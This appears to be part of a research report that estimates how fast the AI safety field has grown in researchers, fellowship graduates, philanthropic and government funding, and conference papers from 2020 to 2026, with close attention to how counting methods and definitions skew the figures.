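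Team names can also mislead. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in 2024 and later disbanded it, moving its seven members to other teams. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. A count based on team names would have recorded its creation and end as changes in alignment staffing, though neither changed the number of technical alignment researchers.

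Safety research has also become harder to separate from product work. DeepMind's safety team used to avoid the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar say the team now thinks current models are similar enough to future ones that progress in aligning them may carry over. Some of its researchers work closely with the Gemini teams to put their methods into the product, and they still publish some of what they learn. The team expects to spend a growing share of its effort on this work. Excluding all product work would therefore make DeepMind's safety effort appear to shrink even if the same people were still working on the same problem.

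## 2025: a count of 600 researchers and what its growth rate means

McAleese's second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, appeared in September 2025. He estimated that 67 active organisations employed 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety, and that about 500 more worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. His fitted growth rates since 2010 were 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% a year for technical organisations.

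McAleese found the organisations through web searches, an AI research tool and a list that Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS shared with him. He then used public information to guess how many staff each organisation had.

The totals in the text and the tables differ slightly. The text gives 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, three of which had closed. The table's 69 rows also add up to 629, but its stated total is still 645, probably because McAleese didn't update it when he merged two entries for Apart Research. Excluding the 25 people at the closed organisations leaves 604 at 66 organisations. For non-technical work, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations and the table gives 489 at 45.

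Errors in single rows matter more than these differences. McAleese counted 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there told him it had about 18. He counted 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which later reported over 100, though probably not all of them are researchers. Using the higher figure in both rows would add about 58 people, or 10% of the total.

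Adding up the rows by category gives 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language model safety and 190 in a miscellaneous group that includes Google DeepMind. Only eight work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal agents. The total of 604 therefore covers technical safety in the broad sense, and far fewer of these people do alignment research in the narrow sense.

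The non-technical total grew 78% a year, from 86 in 2022 to 489 in 2025, but much of that increase comes from a looser definition. In 2022 McAleese lowered his count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, to 4 people after readers objected. In 2025 he counted 25, and someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them do relevant work. The new list also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which opened in 2024.

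### Why the 21% is unreliable

The 21% growth rate depends on the constant-size assumption, that each organisation has had its 2025 number of staff every year since it began. This assumption gives Google DeepMind, for example, 30 safety researchers in 2010, far more than the three or four Farquhar estimated for the end of 2016.

A reader who was active in the field in 2015 told McAleese that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and blamed the constant-size assumption. The rows of his table add up to 56 people for 2015, 30 of them at DeepMind.

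Under this assumption, organisations don't grow after their first year, so all the growth in the series comes from new ones. The 21% therefore mostly reflects when organisations started and how large they were in 2025. For example, Anthropic adds 40 people to the series in 2021, although McAleese counted only 15 there in 2022.

The rate also depends on the period. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 gives 21% a year, as McAleese found. But the totals hardly change before 2016, which pulls the rate down. Between 2015 and 2025, the same totals rise by 27% a year.

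McAleese suggested that a more realistic model might have each organisation start with one person and grow in a straight line. The table below applies both models to his list. For the three organisations that closed in 2024, the straight line ends in that year.

| | 2025 size from the start | Straight line from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
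| Annual growth, 2015–2025 | 27% | 37% |
| Annual growth, 2022–2025 | 16% | 56% |

The straight line fits 2015 much better, since its estimate of 25 people is within the reader's limit of 30. It does badly for 2022, putting Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety at one person each when McAleese had counted 10 at each at the time. New organisations often hire most of their staff within a year or two, as these did, and a straight line misses that. The constant-size assumption errs the other way for Apart Research, putting it at 30 people in 2022 when McAleese had counted 4. Neither column is accurate enough to show how fast the field grew after 2022.

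The total barely rises between 2024 and 2025, and one reader thought the curve was starting to level off. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the list lacked organisations that would open later in the year. Small new groups also take time to become known. Growth in the most recent year of such a count will usually look too slow until someone repeats the count.

Starting from the reader's own figure also avoids the constant-size assumption. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 35% a year, or 41% if there were only 20 people in 2015. But the reader meant research on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's 2025 list includes companies that protect language models against attack and university groups that work on robustness. Some of those 604 people would not have met the reader's definition, so 35% is probably too high for a field defined the same way in both years.

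### Growth between the two counts

McAleese counted 277 technical researchers in September 2022 and 604 in September 2025. That is growth of 30% a year, which would double the field every 2.7 years, and calculating it requires no assumption about the years in between. It is a better estimate for recent years than 21%, but it still mixes real growth with changes in what McAleese counted. Matching the rows of the 2025 table with those in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* partly separates the two.

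| | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 groups listed in 2022 | 197 | 223 |
| "Other": independent researchers, students and trainees | 80 | No such row |
| 20 groups that began by 2022 but were not listed then | 0 | 143 |
| 29 groups that began in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** |

The 21 groups that McAleese listed in 2022 gained only 26 people in three years, or about 4% a year, which equals the net gain at Apart Research alone. Anthropic gained 25 and Google DeepMind 10, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI lost 15. The groups that closed include Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had ten people each. MIRI closed only as a technical group, and McAleese lists it with five people in advocacy. Some of these changes may only reflect different guesses about the same staff.

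Groups that began in 2023 or later account for most of the increase. By the dates in McAleese's table, there are 30 of them, with 243 people. One, a five-person research group in Prague, was already in the 2022 count, which leaves 238 people. Five organisations employ 144 of them. The AI Security Institute has 50. METR has 31 and Apollo Research has 19, and both test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The interpretability groups Goodfire and Transluce have 29 and 15. This growth is real, since none of these organisations existed under these names in 2022, though some of their staff had already worked on safety elsewhere.

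The 143 people at groups that already existed are harder to interpret. The largest of these groups are the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 people, MATS with 20, the Berkeley research centre Constellation with 18 and David Bau's interpretability group with 12. Sharon Li's group in Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang's in Beijing have ten each. The other 14 are smaller:

- EleutherAI, the student team at Harvard, Max Tegmark's group, Dovetail Research, PIBBSS, Dawn Song's group and Epoch, with five people each
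- the groups of Scott Niekum and He He, with four each
- Truthful AI and Lakera, with three each
- CORAL, with two
- Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, who each count as one

Epoch was in the non-technical table in 2022. Most of the rest were missing, although the "Other" row already included MATS trainees and independent researchers. Some of their 143 people were surely doing safety research in 2022, so counting them for the first time in 2025 overstates the field's growth. McAleese also dropped the "Other" row, which makes growth look slower.

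Nobody has published how many people worked at these 20 groups in 2022. The next table uses three possible headcounts for that year: all 143, half of that, or the 52 that linear growth from one person at the start would give. The middle column excludes independent researchers from both years' counts. The last column assumes there were 80 of them in both years.

| Staff of the 20 groups in 2022 | Annual growth without independent researchers | Annual growth with 80 in both years |
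|---|---|---|
| 143 | 21% | 18% |
| 72 | 31% | 25% |
| 52 | 34% | 28% |

Growth from 2022 to 2025 was therefore probably between 18% and 34% a year. The 18% figure is unlikely because it requires all 20 groups to have been at full size in 2022, including the seven that had only just begun. It also counts some MATS trainees twice in 2022. A rate of 25% to 30% seems most likely. These ranges account only for the change in coverage, and errors in the staff estimates could widen them. For example, growth to 604 would be 45% a year if the 2022 total were really 200, or 15% if it were 400.

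A reader noticed that McAleese always revised past years' counts upward, and suggested that the true 2025 total might therefore be 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The argument is partly right, since McAleese does keep finding groups that had existed for years. But part of the upward revision comes from the constant-size assumption, not from missed people. In the three cases above, the 2022 count missed between 52 and 143 people, or 19% to 52% of its own total. If the 2025 count missed people in the same proportion, the true total was between about 720 and 920. The 30% growth rate would then be correct, because equal proportional errors in the two counts cancel out.

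### What training programmes add

Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, which publish better records of their participants than most employers do of their staff. MATS, the largest fellowship in the available data, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. According to BlueDot Impact's podcast *BlueDot Stories*, it has grown from 15 participants to 175. In 2026 it began running three fellowships a year, as announced in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

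MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years when it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded organisations in the field, including Apollo Research. If the 80% rate applies to all 446 fellows, that is about 357 people, equivalent to more than half of McAleese's count of 604.

One programme is unlikely to have trained more than half of the field, so the two numbers probably differ in scope. MATS also trains people in governance and security, who would be in another table or in none. Some alumni are doctoral students or independent researchers and don't appear in any organisation's row. McAleese's count may also be too low.

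An older survey shows how much the share depends on what counts as working in safety. For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues (2024) surveyed people from the first four cohorts and received 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of those who responded, 78% were doing alignment work, made up of 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. A count of staff at organisations would include most of the people with jobs but miss most of the independent researchers.

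The 78% figure is also uncertain because most alumni didn't answer the survey. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, and 78% of the 72 respondents is 56 people. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. It was probably below 78%, because alumni who left the field have less reason to answer a survey from their old programme. A MATS survey in 2025 had 123 respondents but the same weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

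For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by examining the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He too found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. Several of the programmes train people for policy or journalism. He estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

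The totals of different programmes cannot simply be added together, because some people attend more than one. In his data, about 21% of the people had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% did one afterwards. If two programmes each train 100 people and 20 of them attend both, the records show 200 fellows, but only 180 people have entered the field.

A smaller share of participants in less selective programmes stay in AI safety. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that 37% of BlueDot Impact's 2022 cohort now work full time in the field. BlueDot's courses require much less commitment than a three-month fellowship, so 37% and 80% could both be correct. Applying the MATS share to everyone who takes an AI safety course would greatly overstate the number of new researchers.

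Fellows also do research while they train, and McAleese's figure of 20 FTEs for MATS may omit much of it. In the summer 2026 programme, fellows worked for 12 weeks and about 75% were expected to continue for another 6 to 12 months. At that rate, a cohort of 100 would supply 23 FTE-years in the first 12 weeks and another 38 to 75 during the extensions, for a total of about 60 to 100 spread over more than one calendar year. Some fellows work at organisations that McAleese lists separately, so adding this total to the 604 would count some of the work twice.

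The number of fellows has grown much faster than the number of jobs. In April 2026 one field-builder estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical safety fellowships that year. If 80% of them found full-time research jobs, they would add at least 1,600 people in one year, more than two and a half times McAleese's total. The estimate came without a breakdown and may include short or part-time programmes and people who attend more than one. Even so, with this many fellows, it is implausible that fellowships in general place 80% of their participants in new research posts.

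*AI Safety Undervalues Founders* (Kidd, 2025) reports that applications from would-be MATS fellows were growing by 80% a year and applications from mentors by 120%, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. The 25% figure fits the range of 18% to 34%, though it isn't fully independent evidence, because Kidd and McAleese had shared data about organisations. Kidd also runs a training programme, and he was arguing that the field needed more founders to create jobs for its graduates.

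Hiring managers describe the same mismatch. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports, from 25 interviews, that organisations received hundreds of applications for single posts, in one case 670, and still left positions open for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most interviewees were experienced professionals from other fields, many looking for work in operations or policy, so the interviews are weaker evidence about researchers. But they show that more applicants do not necessarily lead to more hires, at least while organisations would rather leave a post empty than make a bad hire.

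### Other headcounts from 2025 and 2026

No organisational count comparable to McAleese's seems to have appeared in the first nine months of 2026. The field-builder who estimated the number of fellows said the field still lacked a reliable headcount for 2026, and cited an estimate from early 2023 as the last good one. Some later summaries repeat McAleese's figures of 600 and 1,100 without new data, so they don't confirm them.

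Broader definitions give much larger totals. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary, 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those at leading AI companies and universities. McAleese's total for technical and non-technical work together is 1,100. The difference could come from people who work on safety part of the time, academics who belong to no safety organisation, or both. Without a breakdown, one cannot work out the number of technical researchers or a growth rate from the larger figure.

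In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. A later summary of the column puts the number at 373 and mentions about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese had counted 90 people across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with only 15 at OpenAI.

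Growth can't explain a gap of this size within six months. Olson's total seems to count everyone in a safety-related role, possibly including content moderators, product testers and policy writers as well as researchers. Treating the two figures as a series would show company researchers increasing from 90 to 373 in half a year, or about 1,600% a year, nearly all of it due to the different definitions.

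The workforce that builds AI systems is far larger and may be growing at least as fast. The Washington policy centre CSET (2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States designed, trained, scaled or deployed AI systems in March 2026, or roughly 860 for each technical safety researcher that McAleese counted worldwide. Most of them build ordinary products and don't advance the state of the art, so the ratio of AI researchers to safety researchers is much smaller. CSET gives this headcount for only one date. It also found that employers posted about 331,000 such jobs in 2025, a fifth of all those it found since 2010, but postings include replacements for people who leave, so they don't show how fast the workforce grew. A reader of McAleese's post used a separate dataset to estimate that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If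 that is right, safety researchers, whose number grew by 18% to 34% a year, have probably been a shrinking share of the people working on advanced AI.

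## 2025 and 2026: single grants above $100 million

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research non-profit that had started the month before, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant was slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's total commitments to technical safety research in 2025. In September, Canada and Germany offered up to C$300 million to the non-profit LawZero, and in October the chip maker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million to British researchers.

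Funding is probably now growing much faster than the number of researchers, but the headline sums in these announcements exaggerate the gap because they combine promises, forecasts and donated computing with money that researchers have spent.

### What the largest funders gave and expect to give

A digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026 lists eleven AI safety funders, with amounts totaling about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Its compiler warned that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. The table compares the digest's figures for four of the funders with what those funders have published.

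| | 2025, digest | 2025, funder's own figure | 2026, digest | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $351M | $1B | The funder gives a similar forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Over $50M, including nuclear work | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $34.9M for all causes | $30M | Middle of a planned range |
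| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | – | $250M | The compiler's estimate |

The digest's compiler added up the public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own total covers technical safety, security and field-building. The digest's total is $49 million higher, and the difference may be policy grants or grants for other risks.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to the same three areas in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, as much as in all of 2025. Yet in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than enlarging existing grants. The forecast matters because this one funder accounts for more than 70% of the digest's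 total for 2025.

Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed over $50 million in 2025, including money to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The digest's $60 million comes from a later post by a Longview staff member. The $350 million for 2026 is not Longview's own plan. The compiler extrapolated it by doubling the $177 million increase in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. If Longview returned to its 2025 pace for the rest of the year, it would direct about $207 million in 2026.

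The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the digest's $35 million figure, but as the total for all causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by subject and estimated that about $29 million went to AI. Some of the rest paid for screening synthetic DNA orders and for fertility research. The AI money also funded much besides technical research. The two largest AI grants went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and the AI Policy Institute.

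About $9.7 million of the fund's total is matching pledges, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if other donors give to the same organisation, so some of that money may never arrive. The fund had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34 million, so its plan to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026 is only a rough guide.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The digest's $250 million figure is a guess at how much of that will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Even if the guess is right, much of the $250 million would go to work outside technical safety.

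### Why $46 million and $400 million are not comparable

McAleese counted $46 million in AI safety grants from this funder for 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. The digest gives $400 million for 2025, which implies growth of 195% a year, but the two figures differ in scope because the digest's covers a whole fund for AI and part of another.

The funder's own totals allow better comparisons, though only from 2024. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, or 109%. Within that, Coefficient Giving reports that technical safety alone rose from $46 million to $157 million, or 241%. (That this $46 million for 2024 equals McAleese's figure for 2023 is a coincidence, and the two are easy to confuse.)

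Technical safety therefore made up about 27% of the broader total in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The 2025 share is 39% if the digest's $400 million is used as the total. These shares are probably more reliable than any estimate from the grants database, where a single grant can pay for several kinds of work. In September 2025, for example, the funder recommended $28.7 million for the research group FAR.AI. According to the copy of the database entry in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, this money covers a larger technical team, internships and fellowships, and a governance team, but the entry doesn't give an amount for each. Other entries are easier to classify, such as the $11.5 million recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which went to a policy think tank, so none of it belongs in a technical total.

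The database also seems to be missing grants. Berger wrote that the $157 million for technical safety was split among more than 200 grants, while the digest found only 226 public AI grants of every kind. If the database were complete, the remaining $243 million would have gone out in fewer than 26 grants averaging over $9 million each. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many technical grants are not public.

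Multi-year grants add to the distortion. If FAR.AI began spending its three-year grant in September 2025 at an even rate, it spent $3.2 million that year, but the 2025 total includes the whole grant, which is nine times as much.

When commitments are rising quickly, they run well ahead of spending. Suppose recipients spend every Coefficient Giving grant in three equal parts, starting in the year of the promise. Their spending in 2026 would be a third of the commitments made in 2024, 2025 and 2026:

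(168 + 351 + 1,000) / 3 ≈ $506 million

That is about half of the $1 billion headline figure. The true figure for 2026 could be even lower, because the funder made many of its 2026 commitments in August or later.

### What the largest awards pay for

The largest awards of 2026 up to mid-October fund people and computing in different proportions. The table also includes two other large grants from Coefficient Giving.

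| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Term or condition | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160M | $52M depends on hiring and computing needs | Researchers and computing |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300M | A maximum | Researchers, a Berlin office and computing |
| UK researchers | Nvidia | $250M | $50M a year for five years | Computing only |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Over $70M | Two years | Expansion of technical safety research |
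| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68M | Three years | Data, benchmarks and economics |

Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a group led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution aims to produce stronger evidence that a system is aligned than experiments alone can give, or to find out why such evidence is hard to get. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, a small part of which will go to researchers elsewhere, and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs.

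Much of the plan relies on automation. Resolution thinks the best AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and it wants its researchers to work alongside them. The grant therefore pays for tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models, and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution does not plan to train large models.

The grant may add few people for its size. If half of the base amount pays for staff over three years, and each person costs $600,000 a year, it supports 30 people. That is 5% of the 604 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025, while the grant is about equal to the funder's whole technical budget that year. The cost per person is an assumption, but Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it doesn't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

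LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. It could be used to estimate the chance that another AI system's action will cause harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high. LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (more than US$200 million) in government funding for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. BetaKit reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but the governments had promised only up to that amount.

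The share of this award that counts as safety funding depends on the definition. Making a system safe by design counts as technical safety in this report. But the Canadian and German ministers also described the award as a way to build national AI capacity, create jobs and reduce dependence on foreign technology. A large computing centre also serves those aims, and it could use much of the money without employing many researchers.

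Nvidia will provide access to computing that it values at $50 million a year, through cloud companies based in the UK, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. The donation does not pay for salaries. Most of the computing will go to the wider British research community, and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported the announcement on 14 October.

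The donor chose the $50 million valuation, and the computing could cost Nvidia's partners much less to supply. The donation is worth that much to researchers only if they can use it all, and a university group with three people and no engineer may have little use for several million dollars' worth. Some of the named groups also work on new ways for AI systems to learn and on open-source model designs, which could improve capabilities as much as safety.

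Britain's public programmes make smaller grants. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants of the Alignment Project, an international programme with £27 million from several partners. If the whole sum went to those 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000. The £27 million is not all public money, because one partner is OpenAI, which announced a $7.5 million commitment in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

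A separate £59 million programme from ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, aims to use AI agents to model critical systems and check mathematically that those systems are secure. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include mathematicians and computer scientists at Oxford, York, Bristol and Pisa. A count of staff at safety organisations would probably miss many of them.

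Smaller awards of computing resources are also appearing. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Such an award may matter a great deal to a doctoral student, but it doesn't add anyone to the field unless someone else pays the student.

### Money per worker

The digest's $550 million comes to about $500,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 people, technical and non-technical, in McAleese's 2025 count. The three main philanthropic funders gave about $80 million in 2023. There is no headcount for that year, but if the workforce grew by the same percentage each year between McAleese's counts of 363 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, it had about 525 people in 2023. That works out to about $150,000 per person.

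Like the funding totals, that comparison is skewed because the 2025 funding covers more funders and more kinds of work. The table adds two comparisons that use the funder's own figures and keep the scope of the funding fixed. The headcounts for 2023 and 2024 are interpolated.

| Money counted | Year | Amount | Workers | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three main philanthropic funders | 2023 | $80M | 525 | $150,000 |
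| Eleven funders in the digest | 2025 | $550M | 1,100 | $500,000 |
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and field-building | 2024 | $168M | 760 | $220,000 |
| The same | 2025 | $351M | 1,100 | $320,000 |
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety only | 2024 | $46M | 466 technical | $100,000 |
| The same | 2025 | $157M | 604 technical | $260,000 |

Funding per worker rose in every comparison, by 44% to more than 200%. The 44% figure is the safest for the field as a whole because it uses one funder and one definition of what counts. It may be too low, because McAleese used a looser definition of non-technical work in 2025, and applying that definition to 2024 would raise the earlier headcount and lower the earlier funding per worker.

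The funding and the headcount cover partly different people, so none of these amounts is the cost of employing one worker. The 1,100 people include about 90 at four AI companies and about 50 each at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, all paid by their employers rather than philanthropists. Dividing the digest's total among the remaining 910 or so people gives about $600,000 each. Philanthropists also pay for fellowships, but the headcount leaves out most of the participants.

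The ratio of funding to staff looks especially high at new organisations. When LawZero launched in 2025, it had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is $1.3 million per person per year. But LawZero planned to hire, and if it averaged 40 people over those 18 months, the figure would fall to $500,000.

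The ratio becomes an implausible measure of spending in 2026. If the workforce grew by 30% to 1,430 people and the digest's $1.8 billion arrived in full, funding would be about $1.26 million per worker, at least twice the $400,000 to $600,000 that McAleese estimated for a safety researcher at a large AI company. Most of the difference would have to go to computing or be saved for later years.

### Are people or money the tighter limit?

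Funders quickly changed their view of what was limiting the field. Berger wrote in March 2026 that by early 2025 technical safety no longer lacked useful lines of research, and that the main bottlenecks had become money and talent. About six months later, his colleague in charge of AI grants wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that her own team was limited mainly by staff time. Both were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of people. But Coefficient Giving was also committing money faster than ever, which makes its claim of a staff shortage credible.

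The terms of the Resolution grant are stronger evidence, because Coefficient Giving tied part of the $52 million to success in hiring. It would have had little reason to do this if it thought experienced alignment researchers were easy to find. Berger also described competing for staff with AI companies where safety researchers could earn millions of dollars a year, and he expected to help other safety organisations raise their pay.

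Higher pay may keep researchers in non-profits, but it also means that funding can rise without more research. If a group of ten people doubles everyone's salary, its staff budget doubles and its output may stay the same. Some large grants will also move existing researchers between employers rather than add new ones. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders among the staff of leading AI companies, and when an employee leaves to start a non-profit, donors take over a salary that the company used to pay.

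Small organisations still have trouble raising money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists groups that the fund's evaluators thought could use more than Tallinn had given them. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for early-stage AI projects, argues that such projects need many more funders, evaluators and organisations. It too has a reason to say so, since it is asking for donations. Still, a $160 million grant to one group does not help an independent researcher who needs $50,000, and grants of both sizes need people to evaluate them.

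There is little direct evidence of unspent money. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, leaving about 45% unspent. A new fund needs time to choose its grants, so the unspent balance doesn't show that the fund ran out of good projects. The money most likely to remain unspent is probably held by grantees that received large multi-year grants in 2026 and have yet to hire.

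Coefficient Giving is committing money ahead of hiring partly on purpose. It expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. New donors could include the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich if Anthropic goes public. Because hiring and planning take time, Coefficient Giving considers money received now more valuable than the same amount in two years. Even if this strategy works, it would at first produce a large gap between commitments and staff.

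The long-unfilled posts and surplus of trainees described in the previous section are consistent with a shortage of particular kinds of people, not a general shortage. The scarcest seem to be founders, grantmakers and experienced researchers who can lead a team, who all take years to train. Established groups with a strong record are now probably limited more by people than by money. Newcomers are still often limited by a lack of paid positions, which require both money and someone senior enough to supervise them.

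Funders can spend more on computing without waiting for those people. If AI systems can do part of the research, as Resolution hopes, tokens and chips could partly replace additional staff. Headcount would then be a less reliable measure of how much research gets done. A team of 30 with $20 million a year in computing might write many more papers than a team of 30 without it, and the number of papers per person would overstate how much the researchers did themselves.

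## Safety papers and their authors, 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro produced the most detailed yearly count of published safety research, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number of safety papers grew by 107% a year over that period, compared with 30% a year for McAleese's count of technical researchers between 2022 and 2025.

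An online analysis, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers only three of the ten conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) but extends into 2026. The table shows both counts.

| | All papers, ten conferences | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share | Safety papers, three conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 8,302 | about 49 | 0.6% | 31 | 0.7% |
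| 2022 | 8,633 | about 77 | 0.9% | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |

Silva and Oduro's other totals leave 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 combined. The table splits them in the same proportion as the three-conference count, so its figures for those years are estimates.

The number of safety papers grew by 68% a year from 2020 to 2023, then more than tripled in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. The jump in 2024 is consistent with a delayed response to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because researchers need months to do the work and get it through review. ICLR's submission deadline, for example, falls in the year before the conference. Papers from 2025 therefore partly reflect staffing and funding in 2024.

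The two counts agree closely but are not independent. Both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, and the three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. The three-conference count also shows that acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so looser reviewing doesn't explain the growth. For 2026, it includes 999 safety papers at ICLR and ICML, or 8.3% of accepted papers, before that year's NeurIPS.

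### How Silva and Oduro classified the papers

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: the safety of highly capable systems, ethics, the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, and everything else. Written rules covered borderline cases. Research on how models represent information counted as safety even if it used toy models, while work on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect counted as ethics. Work on attacks that extract private data from large language models counted as safety, but methods for training on private data counted as ethics.

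Silva and Oduro told the model to keep doubtful papers in the first stage, because the second stage could not recover a paper that the first had dropped. The second stage removed papers where safety was only a side note.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running Gemma 4, a model from another family, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper for the second stage, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.46 for the second-stage decision, although a measure less affected by the large majority of papers that pass was 0.79.

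One of the researchers then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. These labels matched the study's model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases but only 12 of 30 first-stage cases, and all 18 first-stage errors were papers the model should have dropped. This supports the second stage as a correction, although only one person labelled the papers and nobody checked for papers that both models got wrong.

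The second stage also has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that it lowered the share of safety papers by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points every year, which they take as a sign that the first stage's leniency didn't create the trend. But 1.5 points is a much larger proportion of a small share. If the reduction was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, the first stage kept about 140 papers in 2020 and 1,580 in 2025, which is growth of 63% a year instead of 107%. The proportion that passed the second stage would have risen from about a quarter to four fifths. This would mean either that safety became a more central aim of the research or that authors gave it more prominence in their abstracts.

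### What the new papers study

Interpretability accounts for 35% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, red-teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%. Alignment training, agent foundations and scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that people can't easily check) are the topics closest to alignment research in the narrow sense. They make up a quarter of the papers, so most of the papers belong to technical safety more broadly.

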